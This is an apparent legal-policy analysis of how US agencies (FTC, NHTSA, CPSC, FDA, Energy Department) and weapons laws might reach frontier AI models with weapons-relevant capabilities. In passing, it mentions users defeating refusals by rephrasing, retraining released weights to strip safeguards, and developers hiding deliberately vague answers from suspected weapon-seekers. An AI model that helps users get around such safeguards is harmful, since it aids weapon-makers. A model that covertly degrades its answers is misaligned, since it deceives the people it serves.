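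Several developers publish safety policies that commit them to tests or security measures for dangerous models. Suppose one promises not to release any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have approved its safeguards, and then releases such a model without the tests. The developer would have broken a specific promise, and the FTC has brought many cases of this kind against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign for free expression online, strongly criticize the FTC's current AI plans but agree that it has ample authority over AI companies' security and marketing claims.

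The developer would probably answer that nobody chose its chatbot because of a policy on biological weapons. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to consumers, but a developer could try to rebut that presumption when the claim appears in a technical document written mainly for governments and researchers. A hospital that had compared developers' safety records before buying would help the FTC's case more than an ordinary subscriber who had never opened the policy.

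Many developers also reserve the right to change these policies. If a developer openly withdrew its promise before releasing the model, new customers would have little basis for claiming it misled them. Deception law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less and in vaguer terms. California reduces the problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, but they still choose much of what goes into it. A developer could also comply with a simple order against deception by disclosing that its safeguards are weak, which would not protect potential victims of a pandemic.

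Courts have also had little chance to say how these principles apply to AI. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, counted 13 consumer protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website in its March letter to the agency, *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026). None appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. Inside Privacy (2026) notes that the FTC's earlier AI work largely concerned false claims about what products could do.

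### Demands for information and limits on remedies

The FTC can demand information much earlier than it can win a case. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to supply confidential information for a study of their industry, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used this power to examine investments and partnerships involving OpenAI and Anthropic, and in September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots. It could also ask developers about dangerous abilities they had found during training, or how they protect their model weights, without waiting for a sale or an injury. But a 6(b) order can only produce information, not delay a release, and the FTC may not publish the trade secrets it learns.

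To stop a release, the FTC would have to go to court. Section 13(b), the closest thing it has to a preventive power, lets it seek an injunction against a company that is violating the law or is about to, so in principle it could act before the model went on sale. But a judge would have to decide whether injury was likely before anyone had used the model or been harmed by it. An injunction would also come too late if the developer had already published the weights.

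The financial threat is also weak. A developer generally faces no civil penalty for a first unfair practice. The FTC must first obtain an order to stop, and it can seek penalties only if the developer disobeys. In 2018 the maximum was $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, according to Tjoflat, and inflation adjustments have since raised it. At the 2018 rate, a single violation that lasted a year would cost about $15 million. A court might find many separate violations, but they would all have to come after the order, so the penalty could not deter a first violation that was itself the catastrophe.

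The FTC can also penalize a company that knowingly breaks one of its rules, but it has no rule on the safety of frontier models. To write one, it would have to define the unfair practice specifically and complete a formal procedure that often takes years. The FTC can no longer use section 13(b) to get refunds for consumers, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section does not allow courts to order them. Its other routes to compensation are slower and narrower.

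### The Commission's priorities in 2026

So far, the FTC's main policy proposal on AI under Ferguson has concerned accuracy. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to explain how section 5 applied to state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. In July 2026, it responded by proposing its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to answer accurately and do what users ask, so a company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other goal may be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes (hallucinations) do not count as deception. A company can protect itself by disclosing the goal, but a line buried in its terms of service may not be enough, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

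The proposal could discourage some safety measures. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen puts its developer's goal ahead of the user's and may withhold an accurate answer. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that "accuracy" is hard to apply to general-purpose models that must also balance safety and security, and that enforcement could penalize particular views about safety.

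This objection has little force against an open refusal, because the user can see that the model has not answered, and most people would expect it to refuse a request for a weapon. The objection is more serious for hidden measures. A developer might train its model to give deliberately vague answers to a user suspected of making a weapon, or quietly pass the conversation to a less capable model. Telling users exactly when this happens would help people seeking weapons get around it. The FTC aimed its proposal at ideological bias, and its examples include attempts to correct "historical injustices", so a case against a biosecurity filter seems improbable. A cautious company might still prefer not to risk one.

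Public Knowledge and its two partners asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that developers must choose which outputs to train a useful model to produce, so no model has a neutral starting point to return to. They also argue that the First Amendment protects those choices. If courts agreed, some safety orders would become harder to defend too. The FTC could still act against false claims about security, but an order specifying which questions a model must refuse would regulate the content of its outputs.

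Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Only two commissioners voted on the proposal, although Congress designed the agency to have five. TechFreedom had complained in March that both belonged to the same party, which left nobody to write a dissent.

By then the FTC had also turned to the safety of frontier models. It began an investigation in the summer and confirmed on September 30 that it was looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The background included recent disclosures by AI companies of hacking incidents like the one at Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for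 potential consumer harms*). The investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive acts, and the FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarized CBS and ABC reports. By mid-October the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

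This is the closest the FTC has come to acting on catastrophic risk. It does not appear to have filed a complaint or obtained an order in the matter, and no FTC case has tested whether a small chance of mass death makes a practice unfair. The hacking incidents may let the FTC avoid that question, because an intrusion that has already happened is an actual injury. The agency could ask for better containment without proving that anything worse was likely, much as California has done in its suit against OpenAI. It would still have to identify the injured consumers. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers, but its case would be stronger if it could show that an intrusion had exposed individual users' data or cost them money.

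## Can product-safety regulators recall an AI model?

Product-safety regulators can make a company repair, replace or take back things it has already sold, while FTC orders in unfairness cases mostly cover the company's future conduct. Regulators have also used this recall power on software, including the software that drives Waymo's robotaxis. But Congress gave each regulator power over particular kinds of goods, such as cars, toys or medical devices. A general-purpose model is none of these, though a company may build it into any of them.

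### How a recall works

A recall usually starts with the manufacturer. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 30118*, a carmaker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must notify owners, dealers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Regulations give the carmaker five working days to notify NHTSA. If it does nothing, NHTSA can investigate and publish an initial decision that the defect exists. The carmaker may then argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. If NHTSA is not persuaded, it makes a final decision and orders the carmaker to notify owners and remedy the defect for free, by repairing the car, replacing it or refunding the price less depreciation.

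In a bulletin on automated driving, NHTSA (2016) said it considers software, including later updates, to be vehicle equipment. The bulletin is not binding, but it is based on decades of court rulings. NHTSA can find a defect from a record of failures without knowing the engineering cause. That would help with neural networks, whose errors are often hard to explain. If NHTSA does know the cause, it can find a defect before any failures occur.

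The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most things that people use at home, at school or for recreation. Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report a product that breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The last two have no precise test, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Desk Reference Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act*, and the commission's regulations encourage companies to report early. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2064. Substantial product hazards*, the commission weighs the pattern of the defect, the number of products and the severity of the risk. After a hearing, it can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to repair the product, replace it or refund the buyer. Most companies agree to a recall without an order.

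The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it does a medical job on its own, such as reading a chest scan. This depends on the software's intended use, which the FDA judges mainly from labels, advertisements and other statements by the company. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software, including programs for hospital administration and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. It also excluded some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally report this within ten working days. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell users to stop using it. After offering a hearing, the agency can also order a recall.

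### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled an AI system. Its recall reports identify the automated driving system, not the car, as the recalled equipment.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places where faster roads were likely to flood. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo reported the defect on May 1, according to NHTSA's record, while it was still working on a permanent fix.

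Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into closed sections of freeway in Phoenix on six occasions. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software failed to recognize the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall on June 8 and finished updating the software by June 29, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents.

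A similar problem arose in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. It then recalled what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, the only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

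Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic. A car following an officer's directions had a collision after something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on November 6, about two weeks before filing, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

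A company can also install an update everywhere without fixing the problem. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars running it stopped for a school bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo had updated every affected car by November 17 and decided on a recall two weeks later. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

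Waymo could act quickly because it owns every car, can update them all remotely and can keep them off certain roads or out of certain weather while it works on a fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has similar control. NHTSA did not have to order any of these recalls, but its formal procedure would have been slow to get the cars off freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles got them off immediately, because Waymo needs its permission to operate driverless cars in the state.

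### One faulty model in four products

Suppose a general-purpose model sometimes misses the word "not". A carmaker uses it to turn spoken requests into driving commands, and the car takes a turn the passenger told it not to take. A toy company puts it in a talking bear, which tells a child that button batteries are safe to swallow. A medical software company uses it in a diagnostic tool, which reads "chest pain not relieved by rest" as pain that rest relieves and misses a heart attack. The developer also sells the model to the public as a chatbot, which tells someone that mixing bleach and ammonia is safe.

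| Product | Agency that could act | Who would probably receive the order | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | NHTSA | Carmaker | Software update, or removal of spoken commands |
| Talking bear | CPSC | Toy company or retailer | Update, replacement or refund |
| Diagnostic tool | FDA | Company that markets the tool | Correction or withdrawal |
| Chatbot | Probably none | No one | None |

None of these orders would make the developer correct the model. The carmaker could add a filter, the toy company could switch to a rival's model, and the medical software company could withdraw its tool. The chatbot would keep the fault unless the developer chose to fix it, perhaps because these three companies complained. The FDA could act against the chatbot only if the developer promoted it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing heart attacks.

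NHTSA comes closest to having power over the developer. It holds that equipment suppliers must report safety defects, and that even software outside a vehicle may count as equipment if it connects to the vehicle. But the law lets NHTSA order recalls only of vehicles and "replacement equipment", and a model that came with a new car is original equipment. Congress added original equipment to that section in October 2000 but repealed the change nine days later, according to notes in the U.S. Code. NHTSA would therefore normally order the carmaker to fix the defect. It might be able to order the developer to fix it if the developer sold the model directly to drivers as an add-on. Even then, the developer could comply by making the add-on safe without changing the chatbot.

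The CPSC could argue that the model is a component of the bear, because the legal definition of a consumer product includes component parts. The developer would answer that it sold the toy company access to the model, and that the definition excludes things not customarily sold to or used by consumers. This answer is weaker if millions of consumers already use the same model as a chatbot, but to rely on that, the CPSC would need to show that the chatbot is itself a consumer product.

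### Is a chatbot a product?

The U.S. Code's *§ 2052. Definitions* defines a consumer product as an "article" that a company produces or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use. It excludes vehicles and several other kinds of goods. A chatbot isn't excluded for being free, since personal use is enough. People use chatbots at home and at school, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* describes the definition as broad. But it is unclear whether software that isn't part of a physical object is an "article".

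In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things, not digital files sent over the internet. The case did not involve consumer safety, but a developer would cite it. The practice of the vehicle and medical-device regulators helps the CPSC only a little, because they work under different definitions. Vehicle equipment includes any "system, part, or component", and Congress assumed that some software is a medical device when it excluded other software from that definition in 2016.

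The CPSC has mostly dealt with software inside physical products. In 2014 it announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest smoke alarms because a wave of the hand could silence them by accident, and the company fixed them by disabling the wave feature over the internet. In a 2018 notice on connected products, the CPSC described how a bad code change could make a safe product dangerous. The commission does not appear to have claimed authority over a chatbot that runs on an ordinary phone or computer.

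Courts have been more willing to call a chatbot a product in private lawsuits. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The company argued that its app was software, not a tangible good, but on May 21, 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect lay in its design (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?*, 2025). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as extending earlier decisions about addictive design in social media.

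In similar suits in California, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". If a court accepted this, the product claims against OpenAI would probably fail, according to National Law Review, which expects the question to reach the appeals courts before the end of the decade. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. In *Garcia*, however, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at such an early stage of the case.

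*Garcia* gives the CPSC limited support because it was a trial judge's preliminary ruling on Florida liability law, and the parties later settled. A judge reviewing a CPSC order would have to interpret "article" in a federal statute without deferring to the commission. The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine because so many people use chatbots. Since Judge Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas it expressed, a recall over missing age checks would be easier to defend than one over the model's answers about biology.

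### The CPSC's condition in late 2026

President Trump fired the three Democratic members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which would have to test this argument, in May 2025. A judge reinstated them, but higher courts sided with the president. *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026) reports that the judge closed the case on November 30, 2026, citing a September appeals court decision and a June Supreme Court ruling that let the president fire FTC commissioners at will.

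The commission regained its quorum on September 8, when Brien Lorenze joined Karen Sessions and acting chairman Peter Feldman, according to the CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). With Lorenze, three of its five seats were filled.

The CPSC had roughly 500 employees before the recent cuts. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes more than a year of cuts and former employees' fears that the agency is weaker than ever. The CPSC cites an October report in which its inspector general credited its leaders with progress on longstanding management problems. Better management alone would not give it staff who can test a frontier model. In 2025 the White House proposed moving the CPSC's work into HHS, which would require an act of Congress. The CPSC was still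 operating separately in autumn 2026.

### When the danger is not a malfunction

Even if a chatbot were a consumer product, the ability to design a pathogen might not be a defect. A model that designs a pathogen may be working as its developer trained it to, using knowledge that would also help a vaccine researcher. CPSC regulations give the example of a knife, whose sharp blade can seriously injure someone but is not a defect, because the knife needs it to be useful and that usefulness outweighs the risk. A developer would make the same argument about its model's knowledge of biology.

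The CPSC would do better to focus on the safeguards. If the developer built the model to refuse such requests, and users can get around the refusal by rephrasing them, the safeguard has failed. When deciding whether a vehicle is defective, NHTSA counts failures that result from "reasonably foreseeable" abuse by owners, and AI developers know that people will try to defeat their safeguards. But the courts developed that principle for drivers who neglected maintenance or ignored instructions, and might not extend it to a terrorist who deliberately disables a safety feature. If the developer had never built a safeguard, the CPSC would have to show that leaving it out was a design defect, which would again require weighing the model's risks against its usefulness.

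The rarity of the harm might matter less to product-safety regulators than to the FTC. NHTSA gives low frequency less weight when the hazard is severe. In a case about carburetors that could cause engine fires, a federal appeals court accepted that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be unreasonable. But nobody in that case disputed that there would be more fires. If the model creates a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic, most likely nobody would die in any given year, so its risk might not count as unreasonable even under this test. The case also concerned vehicle law, and a court would not have to apply it to the CPSC.

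Some of the CPSC's powers do not require a defect. Companies must report an unreasonable risk even if the product works as designed. The commission can also ask a federal court to act against an "imminently hazardous" product, which the law defines as one that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The court can order a recall. This power fits a dangerous capability better than section 15 does, but the CPSC would have to show that the danger was imminent, perhaps by proving that someone was already using the model to make a weapon.

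### Recalling published weights

A recall can do much less once a model's weights are public, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Car recalls face a milder version of this problem, since some owners never bring their cars in. But carmakers can find most owners through state registration records, and NHTSA can order further notices if too few cars come back. Nobody keeps a comparable register of who holds copies of a model.

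The developer could publish a corrected version, warn the customers it knows about and ask websites to remove the old files. A toy company that had installed the old version in its bears would still have to repair them. These steps would reduce accidents, because most people who use a model want it to work properly. But a person who downloaded the model to make a weapon would have no reason to replace it with a safer version, and offering a refund wouldn't help because the model was free. Others could retrain the corrected version to remove its safeguards. Export controls have a similar problem once the weights are public. A regulator would have to act before publication to prevent such misuse, but neither NHTSA nor the CPSC requires developers to get its approval before publishing a general-purpose model, and the FDA reviews only software with a medical purpose.

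## Do weapons laws and the Atomic Energy Act reach AI models?

For a model that can design a pathogen, weapons laws are a better fit than product-safety law because they apply to everyone and do not depend on a sale. They also let the government ask a court to act before anyone has built a weapon. But Congress aimed the bans on biological and chemical weapons at people who make weapons or knowingly help others make them, and a developer rarely knows that it is helping. The Atomic Energy Act instead restricts information itself, whoever produces it, but only on nuclear subjects.

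### The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Section 175 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), it is also a crime to knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization" in doing so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. Congress passed the ban in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. It did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research, according to a note in the U.S. Code that an AI developer would certainly cite.

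Section 229, the 1998 ban on chemical weapons, covers more kinds of help. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* forbids anyone to knowingly assist or induce another person "in any way" to make, acquire or use one. A violator whose action causes a death faces life imprisonment or the death penalty. The Justice Department can instead sue for up to $100,000 per violation, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. The president can also suspend a violator's right to export. A developer with customers abroad would probably fear losing export rights more than the fine.

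The difference in wording could matter if the attacker acted alone, since one person is not a foreign state and probably not an organization. For a biological weapon, prosecutors would then have to use the general federal law on aiding and abetting and show that the developer meant to help the crime happen.

A general-purpose model is not itself a weapon under the biological or chemical weapons ban. The U.S. Code's *Seizure, forfeiture, and destruction* defines biological agents as microorganisms, infectious substances or their components, and most delivery systems as devices "specifically designed" to spread them. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) likewise covers toxic chemicals, their ingredients, and munitions or equipment specifically designed for using them. A developer therefore does not break either law by possessing a dangerous model, and any case against the developer would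 have to rest on help it gave someone else.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

Suppose an extremist group uses a developer's online model while trying to make a pathogen, and the FBI arrests its members before they can use the pathogen. To convict the developer under section 175, prosecutors would have to prove that the group was developing a biological agent as a weapon and that the developer knowingly assisted the group.

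The group's laboratory and messages could prove the first point. The developer's records of the conversations could help prove the second, although the developer might argue that the model only repeated what was in textbooks. The third point is much harder to prove. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn on the job, so prosecutors would not have to show that the chief executive knew. But someone at the company would have to know more than that the model was risky, because federal courts usually treat people as knowing a result only if they are practically certain of it. The 1-in-10,000 yearly chance in the earlier FTC example is far from that. Even an extremely careless developer could therefore lack the knowledge that section 175 requires.

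Test results would solve part of this problem. If the developer's staff had reported before release that the model gave real help with biological weapons, the company could not claim it was unaware of that capability. But the report would not show that the company knew a particular group was using the model. Similarly, a firm that sells laboratory equipment knows that a terrorist could misuse its products, but that knowledge alone does not make each sale a crime.

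Prosecutors might answer that a model with millions of users makes misuse practically certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 users with violent plans ask for help, and that each independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The developer could then be almost sure that it would help somebody, without knowing whom. The Supreme Court rejected a similar basis for liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil suit over an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. Social media companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms, but the Court held that offering a generally available service and failing to remove those users did not amount to aiding the attack. Prosecutors could distinguish instructions for a weapon from social media posts and point to the words "in any way" in section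 229. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Court refused to read section 229 as broadly as its words allowed, and reversed the conviction of a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox.

The case would be much stronger if the developer knew about a particular user. For example, an employee might read a conversation flagged by monitoring software, conclude that the user was making a weapon, and leave the account open. Warnings from live monitoring would therefore be better evidence than tests before release, which gives developers some reason not to monitor users. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this incentive, because courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company might meet this test if it switched off a monitor that had begun to flag weapons requests, but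 probably not if it had never built one. A developer that publishes its model's weights normally sees none of the conversations people have with copies of the model.

### Injunctions before an attack

The government can also enforce these bans without prosecuting anyone, because sections 177 and 229D let it seek a civil injunction against prohibited conduct or preparation for it. A judge could grant a temporary order within days, before a developer released its model.

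Section 177 has one ground that does not mention knowledge. The government can stop someone from developing or possessing an agent that has no apparent peaceful justification, and the person must then prove a peaceful purpose as a defence. But this ground covers only physical agents, toxins and delivery systems, not models.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests the government could argue that publicly releasing a dangerous model amounts to knowingly assisting weapon-makers. It also suggests that creating a model could count as "preparation" to assist with chemical weapons. The government could make the same argument about biological weapons, because Section 177 also covers preparation. The institute found no precedent for such a suit, since past cases typically concerned people who had, or supposedly had, weapons or their ingredients.

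The "preparation" argument also covers training, but the problem of knowledge remains. The developer would have to be preparing to do something the ban forbids, and a company building a product for ordinary customers is not preparing to help terrorists. The government would have a stronger case if it showed the developer evidence that a named group planned to download the weights and the developer insisted on publishing them anyway, but that case would concern only one release. No agency has regulations under these laws for approving models, and the Commerce Department's licences under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover restricted chemicals, not tools that might help someone make them.

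### Laws on teaching and material support

Three other federal crimes cover helping violent people. None requires the helper to handle a weapon, but each depends on what the helper knew or intended.

| Law | Help it covers | What the developer must know or intend | Has its own injunction provision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (section 175) | Assistance to a foreign state or organization | That it is assisting with a weapon | Yes |
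| Chemical weapons (section 229) | Assistance of any kind to any person | That it is assisting with a weapon | Yes |
| Weapon-teaching (section 842(p)) | Instruction or information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction | That the recipient plans a violent federal crime, or it intends the information to further one | No |
| Material support for a crime (section 2339A) | Most property and services, including expert advice | That the support will be used for a listed crime, including violations of sections 175 and 229, or it intends this | No |
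| Material support for a group (section 2339B) | Similar support to a designated foreign terrorist organization | That the group is designated or engages in terrorism | Yes |

The weapon-teaching law comes closest to describing what a chatbot does, because it covers distributing information "by any means". But prosecutors must show either that the developer wanted a violent crime to happen or that it knew the particular recipient was planning one. Before Congress passed the law in 1999, the Justice Department had advised that a general ban on publishing bomb-making information would face serious First Amendment problems without such a limit. No court appears to have decided whether a model's answer counts as information that its developer distributed.

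The law on support for terrorist groups requires the least knowledge of an attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a supporter need not intend to further terrorism, and it upheld the law even as applied to training a group in peaceful methods. A developer that knowingly sold a designated group access to its model could break the law even if the group wanted only translations. But the developer would have to know who the customer was, and terrorists are unlikely to open an account under their real names. The Court also read "service" to mean activity coordinated with a group or performed for it, so publishing a model's weights would probably not count as a service.

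### Nuclear information and Restricted Data

Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, and the government must generally own or control it. The Atomic Energy Act has a separate category, Restricted Data, for information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The government reads the Act as making this information what lawyers call "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it. On this reading, even information that a private citizen worked out without ever seeing a classified document is secret.

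The Institute for Law & AI points out that an advanced model might produce Restricted Data by inferring it from public sources, even if the model wasn't designed for nuclear work. Under the born-secret theory, the output would be Restricted Data as soon as the model wrote it.

It is less clear whether the model would contain Restricted Data before anyone asked the question. If the training data included a leaked secret that the model could recite, the weights would resemble an encrypted copy of the document. If the model had to work out the answer, it would be more like a physicist who could discover a secret but hadn't yet, and the act restricts what physicists disclose, not what they are able to discover. A frontier model might do some of both, and the developer might not know whether a given answer was recited or worked out.

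Disclosing the data is a crime if a person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. It is also a crime, with a lower maximum penalty, if the person has "reason to believe" the data will be used for either purpose. This should be easier to prove than actual knowledge, and the foreign nation need not be an enemy. But the institute expects it could still be difficult to show in advance that a developer had reason to believe its model would be used for either purpose.

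Test results could matter more under the Atomic Energy Act than under the biological weapons ban. A developer may be unable to tell which of its model's answers are secret, since much of the official guidance on what is secret is classified. If the Energy Department examined the answers and warned the company that they included Restricted Data, the company could no longer claim not to know what it was about to disclose. Evidence that a foreign government was seeking such answers from the model would then do much to prove "reason to believe".

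If the Energy Department believes that someone is about to violate the act, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction before release.

### *United States v. Progressive*

In March 1979, the government invoked the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data.

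Judge Robert Warren of the federal trial court in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that the article was not instructions for building a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. An order that stops publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb was different because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war.

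The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled. In September 1979, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The government can still cite Warren's ruling as an example, but it binds no other court, and the constitutional dispute over born-secret information remains open.

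A developer would rely on the same rule against prior restraints. Mark and Scher write that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety before it could restrain published research. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. If they are right, an order against releasing weights would be easier to defend than the order against Morland's article. The developer would reply that the government objected to the weights only because of the text they could produce. Export rules on software raise similar First Amendment problems.

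Hansen's letter also illustrates how an injunction against one publisher loses much of its value if someone else can reach the same answer. Similarly, a court could stop one developer from releasing a model while a rival trained another with the same ability.

### Permits for models that could produce nuclear secrets

The Energy Department already has a permit system for people who need access to Restricted Data. The Institute for Law & AI describes how it might be extended to frontier models. The department would issue regulations declaring that any model that failed specified safety criteria was likely to be capable of producing Restricted Data, and the model's developer would then need a permit. Depending on how the department wrote the rules, the permit requirement could cover both training and release.

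This is one of the few proposals under existing law that could let the government control a model before anyone outside the company uses it. It would also rely on the department, which understands the danger because it knows more about nuclear secrets than any other civilian agency.

But the legal basis is weak. The existing system gives people access to information that the government already controls, while the new one would cover software because it might someday produce such information. A court that did not defer to the department could easily conclude that Congress never gave the department power over every machine capable of discovering a nuclear secret. The major questions doctrine would make that power even harder to defend if the rules covered most frontier models. The institute adds that a developer could challenge the permit as a prior restraint. Mark and Scher, however, expect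 courts to accept a system of advance approval with proper procedural safeguards, though they think Congress would have to create it.

An injunction against one model would have a better chance in court than a general permit system, because the government could show the judge the model's actual answers in a closed hearing instead of asking the court to accept a prediction about a class of software. But even if either succeeded, it would cover only nuclear information, so a developer could comply by making its model refuse nuclear questions without changing its ability to design a pathogen.

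### The select agent program

The Federal Select Agent Program is the closest thing to a permit system for pathogens. HHS and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the program, which controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents and toxins. Congress strengthened these controls in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to news organizations and senators, killing five people and sickening 17 others.

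Some related crimes require less knowledge than section 175 does. Anyone who transfers a listed agent to an unregistered person can go to prison for up to five years if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient was not registered. A careless developer might meet a standard like that. But the crime is transferring the agent itself, not a file that describes how to make it. It also covers only listed agents, and a model might design a new pathogen that is not on the government's list.

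The broader argument rests on HHS's duty to establish security measures that keep listed agents away from terrorists. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an article in the *Journal of Emerging Technologies* argues that this duty lets HHS require DNA synthesis companies to check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. This is plausible because a DNA company could unknowingly ship the material a terrorist needs. An AI developer is a further step away, because it supplies information that someone would still have to turn into a physical organism.

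The wording of the 2002 law makes that extra step difficult. Congress put the duty under a heading about transfers of listed agents, and HHS's regulations under it deal only with approving those transfers. The institute expects that courts would strike down an AI licensing system based only on that duty. HHS would have a stronger legal case for checking what registered laboratories do with AI tools, but this would not reach a developer that handles no pathogens.

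Congress wrote a stricter law for the smallpox virus. Section 175c makes it a crime to knowingly make or possess the virus without HHS authority, whatever the purpose, and sets a minimum sentence of 25 years. Congress found that no private person or company had a legitimate reason to have the virus without explicit government authorization. It could hardly make the same finding about a general-purpose model, so a licensing law would have to distinguish acceptable models and uses from dangerous ones.

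### Nuclear testing by agreement

The Department of Energy tests models without relying on any of these doubtful readings. Its *AI* describes the department as leading the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so its staff can judge answers that a developer's staff may not be cleared to evaluate.

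Anthropic began working with the NNSA on such tests in April 2024. They later built a classifier with the department's national laboratories. The classifier is a separate AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and worrying ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, and Anthropic has used it on live conversations with its Claude models. If such a system leads staff to a user who is seeking a weapon, the company can close the account. If the company does nothing, prosecutors have better evidence that it knew what the user was seeking.

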